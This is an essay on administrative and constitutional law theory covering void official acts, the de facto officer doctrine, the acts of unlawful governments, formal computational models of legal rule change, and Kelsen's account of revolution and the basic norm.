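Two criminal cases show that the effect of an unlawful official act can depend on what the offence requires. Mr Wicks was prosecuted for breaching a local planning authority's enforcement notice, and argued that the notice was unlawful. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that the statute required only a notice valid in form, so the criminal court could convict him even if the notice was unlawful in substance. In an earlier case, a man named Head was charged with a sexual offence against a woman in an institution for people whom the law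 then called mental "defectives". The doctors' certificates and the order sending her there were faulty, and because the offence depended on their validity, the conviction could not stand.

The same void act can support one official's decision and not another's. Elliott and Murray (2025), in *In Defence of Classical Administrative Law*, point out that a police officer can lawfully arrest someone for breaking a void byelaw, since the power of arrest requires only that the byelaw exist in fact, but a court cannot convict that person, because a conviction requires a valid byelaw. In *Boddington* (1998), a passenger who had smoked on a train argued that the operator had no power to ban smoking in every carriage. The House of Lords held that it had that power, but accepted that he could argue the byelaw was invalid as a defence in a magistrates' court, even though that court has no power to quash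 a byelaw.

Parliament sometimes specifies whether a second actor's act is valid when the act it relies on is not. Under the Marriage Act 1949, a marriage in a registered building is valid even if the building was never properly certified as a place of worship. The auction house faced a similar choice when it worded its condition for bidding, and that wording determined whether Ben's forged entry in the register would work.

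Most statutes are less explicit, and judges have to infer what Parliament intended. Solicitors Journal's *Dealing with 'the domino effect'* reports an English judge's warning of "administrative chaos" if a void act invalidated every later act that depended on it. The judge would look at the statute's wording, history and policy, and at what would happen if the later power required a valid first act. Forsyth also suggests weighing human rights and substantial injustice. His principles are, he concedes, less concrete than he would like, and his theory is better at explaining decided cases than at predicting new ones.

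The UK Supreme Court has since moved away from calling every unlawful act void. In *Majera* (2021), an immigration tribunal had granted a man bail without a formality required by statute. The Home Secretary treated the bail order as void and imposed her own restrictions on him. The Supreme Court held that an order of such a tribunal must be obeyed until it is set aside, and Lord Reed said it was an oversimplification to treat unlawful administrative acts as simply void.

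Thomas Adams had gone further in *The Standard Theory of Administrative Unlawfulness*, where he argued that an unlawful act is valid until a court invalidates it, as the court has a duty to do. Elliott and Murray reply that a smoker on a train would then have broken a valid byelaw, even if the byelaw was unlawful, and a court without the power to quash it would have no clear basis for acquitting him. They think *Majera* could have reached the same result through Forsyth's theory, if the Home Secretary had the power to impose restrictions only when no bail order had in fact been made. This reading seems preferable to Adams's because it accounts for the result and leaves the smoker his defence. But it also means that the bail order still binds the man in practice, even though it is void in theory.

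### Officials without a valid title

Sometimes the defect is in the official's appointment. Courts in the United States deal with this through the de facto officer doctrine, under which the public can rely on the acts of someone who holds an office without lawful title. A Connecticut chief justice set out four situations in *State v. Carroll*, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted them in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886):

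- There was no known appointment, but the person's reputation, or the public's acquiescence, led people to treat him as the officer.
- The appointment was valid, but the officer missed a requirement such as taking an oath.
- The appointment was void because the officer was ineligible or the appointing body lacked the power, and the public did not know this.
- The appointment came from an unconstitutional law, before a court had declared the law unconstitutional.

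In *Norton*, Justice Field explained that the de facto doctrine protects members of the public who deal with officials. They cannot investigate each official's right to office before they apply for a licence or appear in court, and endless confusion would follow if every litigant could challenge it. In Tennessee, for example, the constitution required judges to be at least thirty, but the state's courts held that a younger judge's decisions were binding until he was removed through the proper procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court likewise upheld a sentence in *In re Manning* (1891) because the court was lawful and the judge was at least a de facto judge.

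The de facto officer doctrine does not protect the officer's own claims. In *Waterman v. Chicago & Iowa Railroad* (1892), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person who sues for the salary of an office must show that he holds it by right. A citizen can therefore rely on a certificate even when the official who signed it cannot rely on the same appointment to claim his salary.

*Norton* also set a limit on the doctrine. In March 1867, Tennessee's legislature replaced the county court of Shelby County, which consisted of elected justices of the peace, with a board of five commissioners. The justices sued within a month. While their case was on appeal, the commissioners bought $300,000 of stock in a railroad company and paid with 300 county bonds of $1,000 each. Tennessee's highest court later held that the legislature had no power to replace the county court. Norton sued the county on 29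 of the bonds.

The Supreme Court ruled against him. Field reasoned that a person with a defective title can be a de facto officer only if the office itself exists, and the office of commissioner had never legally existed. He wrote that an unconstitutional act is "as inoperative as though it had never been passed." The commissioners were therefore usurpers, and the bonds were void.

Norton also argued that the county had ratified the bonds when the justices returned and levied a tax to pay them. But buying the stock required a majority of all 45 justices to be present, and only 22 attended the first tax meeting and 12 the second. A new state constitution then required the approval of three-quarters of the voters. Field held that a body can ratify only what it has the power to do, so from then on the county court could not have ratified the purchase even with every justice present. Courts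 have sometimes been more lenient. *Unconstitutional Legality* (Peftinas, 2025) describes how Pakistan's highest court let the Governor-General retroactively validate a whole body of invalid laws.

This limit fits poorly with the reasons for the de facto officer doctrine. Bondholders had dealt with people who appeared to run the county, the county had paid interest for years, and it kept the railroad stock. Whether the defect lay in the appointment or in the office made no difference to their reliance. In the court's favour, the county's justices had challenged the commissioners from the start, so a careful buyer could have found out about the dispute. A year after *Norton*, in *Leach v. People ex rel. Patterson*, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the acts of a county board that voters had elected under a statute they supposed to be valid, although the losing side had cited *Norton*. Unlike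 the commissioners in Tennessee, the Illinois board had acted for a time "without question".

A better argument for the limit is that if an unconstitutional statute could create a de facto office, a legislature could set up a rival to a constitutional court, and the rival's judgments would stand until somebody stopped it. Kentucky's legislature had tried this when it purported to abolish the state's Court of Appeals and appointed a new one. The old court held, in a case that Field quoted at length, that the new judges' acts were "totally null and void" as long as the constitution remained in force.

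The Kentucky judges made an exception for a complete revolution. They wrote that when usurpers have taken over every department of government, necessity requires courts to recognise the acts of the de facto executive, legislature and judiciary. The exception does not cover usurpers who capture only one court, so that court's acts are invalid.

### Unlawful governments judged from outside

Judges who sit under a usurper's government face a conflict of interest that outsiders do not. Three cases show how courts and an arbitrator ruled on unlawful governments from outside or after their fall.

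Texas declared its secession from the United States in 1861 and joined the Confederacy. Its wartime government sold federal bonds belonging to the state to two men, White and Chiles, in return for medicines and cotton cards (tools for preparing cotton for spinning). After the war Texas sued to recover the bonds. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the U.S. Supreme Court held that secession had been void and that Texas had never left the Union, but it recognized that the wartime government had been the state's only actual one. Chief Justice Chase wrote that the government's acts necessary to peace and good order among citizens, such as those concerning marriage, inheritance and the transfer of property, were in general valid, while its acts in support of the rebellion were in general void. The Court placed the bond sale among the void acts, so Texas got its bonds back.

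In 1923 William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, decided as sole arbitrator whether Costa Rica was bound by the acts of a government that had fallen. Federico Tinoco had seized power there in 1917 and held it until 1919. The restored government passed a law cancelling his contracts and some of the currency issued under him, and Britain brought claims for a bank and an oil company. Costa Rica argued that the claims were barred because Britain had never recognised Tinoco's government. Taft disagreed. He found that Tinoco had controlled the country, with little resistance for most of the period, and that other countries' refusal to recognise him because of how he came to power did not show that he lacked control. Taft held that a government in effective control could bind the state, and that a later government could not cancel those obligations simply because the earlier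 one had been unconstitutional.

Both claims nevertheless largely failed on their facts. The bank knew that its money was for Tinoco and his brother as they prepared to leave the country. The oil company's concession included tax privileges that needed the approval of both legislative chambers, but only one had approved it. Taft applied Tinoco's own constitution of 1917, so a usurper's acts could be invalid under rules he had made himself.

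South Africa governed Namibia under an international mandate and stayed after the United Nations General Assembly ended that mandate in 1966. In a 1971 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that South Africa's continued presence was illegal and that its official acts for Namibia after the mandate ended were invalid. The court made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring their effects would harm the people of the territory. South Africa was still responsible to other states even though it had no right to be there, since the court based this liability on physical control of territory.

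Chase, Taft and the International Court all accepted that control without title can have legal effects, but for different reasons. Taft's test was control, and that test helps foreign creditors. The Namibia exception is narrower and protects inhabitants, and South Africa could not use it to strengthen its claim to the territory.

### What a formal model would have to represent

| Doctrine | What it saves | Why | What a model would need |
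|---|---|---|---|
| Annullability (Kelsen) | Defective acts of a public authority, until annulment | Otherwise anyone could disobey by alleging a defect | A status for apparent acts, and a power to annul them |
| Second actor (Forsyth) | A later official's act that relies on a void one | The later power may require only that the earlier act took place | Separate entries for "performed" and "valid" |
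| De facto officer | Acts affecting the public by someone without title to a lawful office | People cannot check every official's title | Whether the office exists, what the public knows, and who is making the claim |
| *Texas v. White* | An unlawful government's ordinary acts, such as those on marriage and property | Peace and good order among citizens | The purpose of each act |
| Tinoco | Obligations of a government in effective control, if valid under its own rules | States and foreigners deal with whoever governs | A test of control, and the usurper's rules |
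| Namibia exception | Registrations of births, deaths and marriages, and similar acts | Ignoring them would harm the inhabitants | Who would bear the loss |

The framework of Artikis and colleagues could already represent the second-actor cases, since a rule can give a court the power to convict when a valid notice exists, or when someone has issued a notice, valid or not. De facto officers are harder to represent because the framework treats validity as a property of an act at a time. Validity would have to become a relation between an act and the person relying on it, so that a marriage certificate could be valid for the couple while the registrar had no right to a salary.

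Whether an annulled decision counts as valid can depend on both the day in question and the day on which someone asks. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have been able to delay the effect of an order quashing an unlawful decision. Elliott and Murray describe an order made on 1 October that takes effect on 1 November. Everyone must treat the decision as valid during October, but from 1 November it counts as never having been valid. They avoid the contradiction by saying that in October the law only treated the decision as if it were valid. A program could avoid it by recording both dates, much as logics of retroactive repeal do for rules. The decision's status on 15 October would be "valid" for someone who asks that day and "invalid" for someone who asks in November.

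Representing the cases about unlawful governments takes two institutions, which Jones and Sergot's logic allows. A couple can be married according to wartime Texas, and under a United States rule, marriage according to wartime Texas can count as marriage. Such a rule would not make the Texan government lawful. The exceptions are harder to write down. A designer can list births, deaths and marriages, but the International Court gave these only as examples, and she may not foresee the circumstances that determine whether ignoring some other act would harm the inhabitants. She would have to give some agent the power to decide such cases, and specify how everyone else should treat the act until that agent decides.

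## Rule changes in formal models, and why a revolution falls outside them

Parliaments and committees change their own rules, so a formal model of them has to represent the changes as well as the rules. Artikis and colleagues assumed that a society's rules stay fixed while it runs. King, Dignum and Jonker dropped that assumption in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016). Their framework includes "rule-modifying counts-as rules", which have the form "A counts as modifying a rule in context C". For example, a majority vote in parliament may count as repealing a tax. Someone has the power to change a rule if, under an active rule of this kind, an act of theirs counts as making the change.

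### Repealing a rule and undoing its effects

In *Regulative and constitutive norms in normative multiagent systems* (2004), Boella and van der Torre had already used counts-as rules to create institutional facts and to regulate changes to the rules themselves. They treated a system of rules as if it were an agent, with obligations as its goals and counts-as rules as its beliefs. But their model does not represent time, as King and colleagues point out, so it cannot represent a retroactive repeal.

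Lawyers distinguish annulment, which removes a rule along with all its past effects, from abrogation, which generally leaves those effects in place. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) gives the example of a 2006 rule under which anyone who earns less than 5,000 euros a year counts as needy, and another that gives needy people a free council house. If parliament annuls the income rule in 2007, a tenant who earns 4,000 euros loses her right to the house, because she now counts as never having been needy. If parliament abrogates the rule instead, lawyers may argue that she keeps the house. If it also sets a new limit of 3,000 euros in 2007 and offers medical aid to needy people, lawyers may argue that her old status does not entitle her to the aid. An effect of the repealed rule would then survive for one purpose but not for another.

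Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model repeal with belief revision, a set of methods for withdrawing a statement from a body of beliefs. One method deletes a conclusion and then generates new rules from the conclusions that remain, with absurd results. Suppose a rule imposes the top rate of tax on high incomes and Nino has a high income. Deleting the fact about Nino's income leaves a rule that imposes the top rate regardless of income, so a change in the evidence about one man changes the legislation. Governatori and Rotolo therefore proposed a logic with two timelines, one for what happens within a given version of the law and one for the succession of versions. Rotolo later found in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010) that revision methods can capture some aspects of annulment and abrogation, under certain restrictions.

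### Versions of an institution

King and colleagues also use two timelines. The designer lists in advance every rule that might ever be in force and records which are active at the start. A rule-changing event switches a listed rule on or off, possibly with effect from a past date. Ordinary events move the institution from one state to the next, as in the auction. A successful rule change also moves it to a new version, which replays the same events from the original starting state under the altered rules. A function R(t) gives the version current at time t, and earlier versions become obsolete.

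Because each version contains a complete history, a rule can make a change depend on its effect on the past. King and colleagues illustrate this with British tax law. A man living in Britain belongs to a business partnership in Jersey. The government has replaced an old rule that taxed such partners with a milder one that creates no new debts for past years. It then votes to remove the milder rule and restore the old one, with both changes taking effect from the beginning. If the government can change any rule from any date, the man owes tax for an earlier year.

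In a variant of the example, the European Convention on Human Rights blocks changes that would retroactively turn innocent people into criminals, and creating a debt for a past year counts there as such a change. The vote to bring back the old rule therefore fails. The vote to remove the milder rule succeeds, because removing a tax creates no debt, so neither rule remains in force. The government surely did not want this result, which arises because the condition applies to each change separately, although the government meant the two as a package.

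King and colleagues require that, in their framework, a rule change occurs if it is legal. If it is not, the change does not occur and the institution continues to operate "as usual". In their simplest case, Ada and Bertrand form a government and can change any rule by voting together, provided that neither is a criminal. At time 1 they vote for a rule under which anyone found guilty becomes a criminal, and at time 2 a court finds Bertrand guilty. At time 3 both vote to repeal the rule, but it stays in force because Bertrand is now a criminal. Ada and Bertrand are still the whole government and they agree, but they have lost the power to change rules because of a rule they made. Nobody else in the example can change a rule, so the loss is permanent.

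### The monarch and the parliament

The hardest case in the paper gives a monarch and a parliament the same power to change any rule, even retroactively. At time 1 parliament enacts a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white. At time 2 someone builds a fence. At time 3 the monarch issues a decree repealing the rule from time 1. At time 4 parliament votes to remove the monarch's power to repeal rules, effective from time 0.

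| Version | Event that creates it | Can the monarch repeal rules? | Fence rule | Must the owner paint the fence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (the start) | Yes | Inactive | No |
| 1 | Parliament's vote at time 1 | Yes | Active | Yes |
| 2 | The monarch's decree at time 3 | Yes | Inactive | No |
| 3 | Parliament's vote at time 4 | No | Active | Yes |

In version 3, the monarch still issues his decree at time 3, but he lacks the power to repeal anything, so the decree is void. The fence rule and the owner's duty to paint the fence are therefore active again, although parliament's last vote did not mention fences. Version 2 remains on record as the version that was current when the monarch issued his decree. Whether the owner must paint the fence thus depends on when someone asks, as with delayed quashing orders.

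When two changes to the same rule conflict, the later one prevails, but this helps only people who still have the power to make a change. Nothing in the example ranks parliament above the monarch. Suppose that at time 3 he had instead decreed that parliament had never had any power to change rules. Parliament's vote at time 1 would then have had no effect, so the fence rule would have disappeared, and parliament could not have replied at time 4. The monarch would have legally taken all legislative power for himself. The framework can therefore represent one officeholder stripping another of power, as long as a rule empowers him to do so.

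### Can a rule authorise its own replacement?

A body with the power to change rules can also use that power to change the power itself. In another of King and colleagues' cases, parliament votes at time 1 to remove its own power to remove rules, retroactively from time 0. If the vote succeeds, parliament had no such power at time 1, so the vote cannot have succeeded. King and colleagues resolve this by making each rule-changing event optional in the versions it can affect and selecting the history that keeps as many of these events as possible without contradiction. In the resulting version, parliament votes, but the vote has no effect and parliament keeps its power.

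Alf Ross thought that a rule's amendment of itself was contradictory even without any retroactive effect. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, sets out a simplified form of his argument. Suppose that a constitution's amendment clause makes an amendment valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it within seven years. The states use this procedure to adopt a new amendment clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets some other, incompatible condition. Ross regards the change as a logical inference:

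1. If three-quarters of the states ratify the new clause in time, it becomes valid law.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified it in time.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid law.

The first step relies on the old clause, which makes its own procedure the only valid one. The conclusion makes a different procedure the only valid one, so it contradicts a premise. An inference is invalid if its premises are consistent and its conclusion contradicts one of them.

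Suber argues on Ross's behalf that this inference is invalid even if the two clauses are never in force at the same time, because the new clause gets all its authority from the old one through the inference, and an inference does not become valid when its premise later expires. Suber himself thinks the contradiction is real but that the law tolerates it. By his count, 47 American states had amended their own amendment clauses, and no court had struck down any of these amendments. He concludes that "law is what is accepted as law".

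Ross's argument depends on treating a change in the law as an inference. King and colleagues treat it as an event with a date, so parliament votes while the old clause is active and the new clause becomes active in the next state. Their definitions therefore include the reply to Ross that appeals to time. That reply would not satisfy Ross, but a program that computes the next state from the present one need not deduce the new clause from the old. Suber says that changing a legal rule involves causation as much as inference.

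Suber also uses Hart's distinction between continuing and self-embracing powers to make law. A continuing power cannot irrevocably limit itself, while a self-embracing power can. Under King and colleagues' definitions, parliament's power is self-embracing for the future, because parliament can vote to end it from now on while the power is still active. After such a vote, if no other body can change the rules, they are permanently fixed, as they are for Ada and Bertrand. Suber notes that if self-amendment is contradictory, every amendment clause is already fixed in this way, and only "illegal or extra-legal means such as revolution" could change it.

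### Why a coup is not a transition

King and colleagues do not discuss revolutions. The argument in this part is not theirs, but it needs only three features of their definitions:

- A rule-changing event occurs only if an active rule connects some other event with it. A vote, an arrest or a gunshot never changes a rule directly.
- A rule-changing event can only switch on or off a rule that is already on the designer's list.
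- Every version begins from the same starting state.

A rule in the starting state must authorise the first change, because no other rules are active yet. The second change needs authorisation from a starting rule that is still active or from a rule that the first change activated. Every later change likewise needs authorisation from a rule that is active at the time. A chain of authorised changes therefore connects each active rule with the starting state, and a set of rules that no such chain reaches can never come into force.

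Suppose that at time 5 some colonels arrest the members of parliament, proclaim that parliament no longer exists, and announce that their own decrees are law. The arrests and the proclamation are events in the model, but no active rule lets a colonel's proclamation change the rules. R(5) is therefore the same as R(4), and parliament still has the power to legislate, although its members are in prison. If they never meet again, the last version of the rules before the coup stays current forever, and parliament's power becomes what Marino and colleagues would call ungrounded.

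The colonels might try to supply the missing link retroactively, by decreeing that colonels' decrees have always had the force of law, which would make this decree valid too. This would fail in King and colleagues' framework, which allows retroactive changes, even if the designer had put such a rule on the list without activating it. The framework builds the institution's history in successive passes, beginning with an empty history. In each pass, a rule is active only if it was active at the start or if a change in the previous pass activated it. The colonels' rule was not active at the start, and only their own decree could activate it, so it never becomes active.

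In *Governing Governance* (2016), a thesis that sets out the same framework, King describes lawmakers as loosely tied in how they should design rules but "strongly tied" in how and when they can change them. These limits don't bind the colonels because they apply only to changes made under the institution's own rules. In Suber's terms, the framework is formalist. For a formalist, any change in the law is revolutionary and unlawful unless it comes from earlier law through "an unbroken chain of permission and authority".

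An unbroken chain does not show that the change was voluntary. If the colonels make parliament vote at gunpoint, the vote changes the rules unless they require free consent, as with the president's decree. Suber mentions a real case, Japan's constitution of 1946, which the Japanese parliament ratified under pressure from the Allied command during the military occupation. Some Japanese scholars therefore argue that it is invalid, but under a rule that requires only a vote, it would be as lawful as any other. The argument excludes changes that bypass the existing procedure, whether or not anyone uses force.

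### One coup, two institutions

Instead of one institution that changes, a modeller can represent a coup as two institutions that exist side by side. Let o be the old constitutional order, and let n be the order in which the colonels' decrees are law. Each has its own list of rules, its own starting state and its own function R. With Jones and Sergot's index, Dₒ(parliament can legislate) and Dₙ(only the colonels can legislate) can both be true. The same events then have different results in each:

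| Event | Under o | Under n |
|---|---|---|
| The colonels decree a curfew | There is no curfew | There is a curfew |
| The colonels appoint a judge | She is not a judge | She is a judge |
| Members of parliament meet abroad and vote to repeal the curfew | The vote is valid but there is nothing to repeal | The vote is void |
| The new judge sentences a man for being out at night | The sentence is void | The sentence is valid |

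The guards lock the man in prison whichever column is right. Both institutions apply to the same brute facts and differ only in what those facts count as.

The colonels' proclamation cannot have created n, although they may believe that it did. A proclamation counts as something only under rules that are already active, so the modeller has to supply n with a starting state in which the colonels can already make law. The modeller also has to supply a starting state for o, which may itself have come from an earlier revolution. Suber argues that some power, such as a contract or a revolution, must make law from its own strength, because otherwise the series of authorisations would be infinite. Kelsen's "first constitution" has the same position in a legal order as the starting state has here. The chains of authority in n and o therefore both begin with something that no earlier rule in the chain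 authorised. The chain in o is longer, but neither list contains a rule that gives the longer chain priority.

Neither o nor n determines which of them is in force in the country. R selects the current version within one institution, and King and colleagues define no similar function for selecting among institutions. The drafters of o could add a rule that no other legal order is valid on the territory, but the colonels could add the same rule to n, and each order would then be invalid under the other.

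Adding a third institution does not settle the question either. International law might contain a rule that a government in effective control binds the state, which was roughly Taft's test in the Tinoco arbitration. King's thesis also models institutions at several levels, in which higher ones set standards for the rules of lower ones. But if i is international law, it follows only that the colonels are the government according to i. This changes nothing under o unless o already has a rule that gives effect to such findings, and a constitution's drafters have little reason to include a rule that benefits whoever overthrows it.

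### Making success count as authority

Adding the missing rule to o can bring the coup back inside a single institution. Suppose this rule counts anyone who controls the capital for thirty days as the legislature. The colonels' success is then an event that an active rule connects with a change, and the chain of authority stays unbroken. The rule could also work retroactively, so that once the colonels had held the capital for thirty days, a curfew they had decreed on day 5 would become valid from day 5.

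This approach makes the coup a transition only by making it lawful. The thirty-day rule is an unusual way of choosing a legislature, and colonels who take power under it have followed the constitution. A revolution in Kelsen's sense replaces a constitution in a way that the constitution does not provide for, so it still falls outside the model, as does a coup against a constitution without such a rule.

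Because the thirty-day rule is a rule of o, parliament can repeal it, and a parliament that feared its army would probably do so early. If the designer makes the rule impossible to repeal, the colonels cannot repeal it after they win, and the next officer to hold the capital for thirty days lawfully replaces them. The designer of a model can enter "the colonels have held the capital for thirty days" as an event, but in a country where fighting continues in the suburbs, somebody has to decide whether they have, and that decision may fall to judges the colonels have appointed.

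The closest thing in real law may be the American idea of a right to overthrow the government. Suber discusses the Declaration of Independence, which gives the people a right "to alter or to abolish" a government that destroys the ends for which it exists. Similar clauses appear in state constitutions, and Suber observes that every one calls the right "inalienable" or "indefeasible". He thinks this suggests a continuing power that the people cannot use to abolish that same power, and perhaps an appeal to a higher, moral law. Such a clause writes a form of overthrow into the rules, but it gives the right to the people. An army does not acquire it by winning, and the colonels would have to show that they were acting for the people.

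### Letting obedience choose the institution

Another approach leaves both lists of rules alone and adds a function F(t), whose value is the institution in force at time t. A program can compute R from the rules and the events, but it would need observations of people's behaviour to compute F. For example, F(t) might be the order whose commands officials and the public mostly obey. Kelsen's effectiveness is a fact of this kind. Suber, following Hart, similarly holds that the ultimate rule of a legal system gets its validity from people's acceptance and not from another rule. The coup is then the moment when F changes from o to n. This approach works for any constitution, whatever its drafters wrote about coups, and it treats the colonels' acts as void under o throughout.

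Obedience is hard to observe because most behaviour complies with both orders. If the colonels have kept the traffic code, a driver who stops at a red light obeys o and n equally. Evidence comes only from points where the two orders conflict, such as whether soldiers follow the old minister or the new one, and whose signature the central bank accepts. This evidence may be mixed, with the police obeying the colonels while a distant province and most of the embassies follow parliament. The modeller then has to choose a threshold, let F take different values in different places, or accept that for some weeks neither order is in force.

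Suber identifies a deeper difficulty when officials themselves rely on acceptance. Suppose that judges begin to enforce the colonels' decrees on the ground that people obey them. In Hart's theory, the regular practice of officials shows what the rules of their system are, so the judges' practice shows that the system has a rule that obedience confers authority. Acceptance was supposed to support the legal system from outside, but it is now part of the content of a rule inside the system. Suber calls the result a "rule-bound web of self-justification". In the model, the judges have turned F into a version of the thirty-day rule, and one can ask which institution made that rule valid.

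This objection does not affect everyone who might use F. A historian can use F to date the end of the old order, and a merchant can use it to predict whose import licences customs officers will honour. Neither needs a rule that obedience creates authority, because they are only describing de facto control. But a judge deciding whether the man arrested at night broke the law also needs a reason why obedience to the colonels should make their curfew binding.

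## Kelsen's account of revolution and its critics

Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) held that obedience alone cannot make the colonels' curfew binding, but that once people generally obey the colonels, lawyers stop interpreting events through the old constitution and treat the curfew as law. He tried to reconcile these claims in his *Pure Theory of Law*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, he called the theory "pure" because he wanted to explain law without political ideology or moralising and without reducing it to natural or social science.

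### The chain of norms and the basic norm

To call a norm valid, Kelsen writes, is to say that it is binding, so that people ought to do what it prescribes. But the fact that something is the case never implies that anything ought to be. The colonels' announcement of a curfew is a fact, so it cannot be the reason why anyone ought to stay indoors. Only another norm can be the reason. Kelsen illustrates this with the Ten Commandments:

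1. One ought to obey God's commands.
2. God issued the Ten Commandments.
3. Therefore one ought to obey the Ten Commandments.

The conclusion that one ought to obey the commandments follows only if God issued them, but Kelsen calls this fact merely a condition. The reason for the conclusion is the norm that one ought to obey God. His account of revolutions depends on the same distinction.

Kelsen asks why any legal norm is valid. For example, why is a hanging an execution and not a murder? It is an execution because a court sentenced the man to death under a criminal statute, which a legislature had enacted under a power that the constitution gave it. That constitution may be an amended version of an older one, but the series has to stop at a first constitution that no earlier one authorised. Its makers either broke a previous constitution or made one for a territory that had never had its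 own, and Kelsen says that it became valid "in a revolutionary way". The founders of many long-established states were therefore once in much the same position as the colonels.

Nobody had the power to make the first constitution, so the reason for its validity cannot be a norm that somebody made. Since the reason must still be a norm, Kelsen concludes that lawyers presuppose one, which he calls the basic norm. Its short form is "One ought to behave as the constitution prescribes." In the longer form, officials ought to carry out coercive acts, such as hanging and imprisonment, as the first constitution and the norms made under it prescribe. The basic norm settles only how law comes into existence, and Kelsen accepts that any kind of content might be law.

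People can presuppose the basic norm without approving of the constitution, and they can also refuse to presuppose it. An anarchist who refuses will see only power relations where others see law. But Kelsen thought an anarchist law professor could still describe what the law requires by arguing as if she accepted the basic norm. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls such claims "detached", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a Catholic priest who is an expert on Jewish law. In 1966 Kelsen even called the basic norm a typical fiction, as Harris (1971) notes in *When and why does the Grundnorm Change?* ("Grundnorm" is German for "basic norm").

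### What a revolution changes

Under Kelsen's principle of legitimacy, the norms of a legal order stay valid until they end or are replaced in the way the order prescribes. King and colleagues' framework applies this principle without exception, but Kelsen makes an exception for revolutions.

Kelsen counts any unconstitutional change of constitution as a revolution, whether or not anyone uses force, whether the people responsible attack the government or belong to it, and whether they are a mass movement or a small group. A president who gives himself unlimited powers without authority makes a revolution in this sense if he succeeds, even if nobody goes into the streets.

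Violence is therefore a poor guide to when a revolution took place. In June 1789 the commoners withdrew from the Estates-General, an assembly that Louis XVI had summoned, and renamed themselves the National Assembly. Three days later they announced that they intended to give France a constitution, and on 27 June the king recognised the Assembly. *Legal Revolutions* discusses whether this broke the continuity of the legal order, since the king's authority had until then been absolute. If the Assembly got its power from the king's recognition, the chain of authority was unbroken at that point. If it got its power from its own declaration and the king merely gave way, then on Kelsen's test the break came in June, before the storming of the Bastille.

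Kelsen holds that an attempted revolution changes the law only if it succeeds. The basic norm refers only to a constitution that somebody has established and that is effective, which means that people by and large apply and obey the norms made under it. When the old constitation loses its effectiveness and the new one gains it, lawyers begin to presuppose a new basic norm. For example, if a parliamentary democracy replaces an absolute monarchy, lawyers treat votes in parliament, rather than royal decrees, as creating law. If the attempt fails, lawyers have no reason to change their presupposition, and the rebels are guilty of high treason under the old constitution. Kelsen concludes that the principle of effectiveness limits the principle of legitimacy.

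In the example of the colonels' coup, the basic norm specifies which institution's starting state a lawyer should use, and effectiveness determines whether that is the starting state of the old order o or of the new order n. On the night of the coup nobody can yet know which it will be, or whether the colonels' first decree will turn out to be valid legislation or evidence of a crime.

A revolution usually abolishes only the constitution and some politically important statutes. Kelsen argues that the new constitution validates the other statutes, expressly or tacitly, so it is wrong to say that they "remain valid". He calls this process reception, much as German law once took over Roman law, and regards it as the creation of law. If colonels seize power and keep the traffic code, drivers must still stop at red lights, but their obligation now rests on the colonels' constitution. Statutes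 that the new order does not take over lose their validity. The old constitution's officials also lose their authority, so a judge who stays in her post needs a new legal basis for holding it.

### Is a fact the ground of the norm?

Kelsen wanted to avoid two extremes. If the validity of law had nothing to do with its effectiveness, a constitution that everyone had forgotten would still be law. If validity and effectiveness were the same thing, nobody could ever break a valid law. He therefore made effectiveness a condition of validity but not the reason for it. He compares this with a man who must have been born, and must eat, in order to live, although his life is not the same thing as his birth or his meals. Applied to the colonels, Kelsen's argument runs:

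1. One ought to behave according to the constitution that is actually established and effective.
2. The colonels' constitution is actually established and effective.
3. Therefore one ought to behave according to the colonels' legal order.

This argument has the same form as the one about the Ten Commandments, so Kelsen does not derive an "ought" from an "is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he nevertheless relies on social facts. If a population's actual practice completely determines the content of its basic norm, then those facts seem to explain what the law is, which is the kind of explanation he set out to avoid.

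A lawyer who has fled abroad could presuppose a different norm, that one ought to behave according to parliament's constitution until somebody lawfully changes it. She could then argue, just as validly, that the colonels are traitors. Kelsen excludes her norm by stipulating that a basic norm refers only to an effective constitution, and he defends this by saying that a legal order undeniably loses its validity when it ceases to be effective. Most lawyers probably do speak this way, at least after a few years, but how lawyers speak does not show that the exile is mistaken. The objection therefore seems to succeed against Kelsen's claim to have explained legal validity without relying on social facts, though it leaves his logic intact.

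Kelsen's other reply relies on international law. *The Drive towards Substance in Kelsen's Pure Theory of Law* (2026) emphasises that for Kelsen effectiveness is itself a legal principle, under which international law authorises whoever establishes effective power in a territory. The first line of the argument is then a norm of international law, so lawyers no longer have to presuppose it, but they still have to presuppose a basic norm for international law itself.

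This reply also changes Kelsen's account of revolution. In a 1945 book he wrote that a successful coup does not destroy the identity of the legal order it changes, as long as the territory stays essentially the same. Spagnolo (2013) explains in *Kelsen and Raz on the Continuity of Legal Systems* that international law then authorises the new constitution. Kelsen supported this view by pointing to the widespread feeling that Russia was the same state under the tsars and the Bolsheviks. The orders o and n would then be two versions of one legal order, and the coup would be a lawful transition under international law.

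Kelsen's reply works only if international law ranks above the national legal order even when that order has no rule giving effect to international law. Harris considers the reply weak. He says the supposed rule that only effective law is valid in a territory is highly controversial, and he points out that national law is subordinate to international law in some countries but not in others. He adds that Kelsen deduced both the rule and the supremacy of international law from his concept of validity, without evidence from the law itself.

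Kelsen thought that lawyers could logically start from international law, or could treat their own country's legal order as the highest and derive the validity of international law from it. He regarded the choice as political. *The Drive towards Substance* argues that he should have ruled out the second option, because a state that treats international law as binding only by its own consent denies that it is really law. That argument depends on the political value of peace between equal states, and so gives up part of the purity Kelsen wanted for legal theory.

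### How much obedience is enough?

Kelsen never says how many people must obey a new constitution, or for how long. *The Drive towards Substance* reports that in the 1934 edition of his book he says behaviour must correspond to the legal order "to a certain degree". He excludes two extremes: if nobody obeyed, there would be no legal order, and if no behaviour could violate the norms, they would be pointless. In the later edition he adds that a few violations do not matter, but that a particular norm can lose its validity if nobody ever applies or obeys it. Spagnolo reads him as requiring that a loss of effectiveness be lasting.

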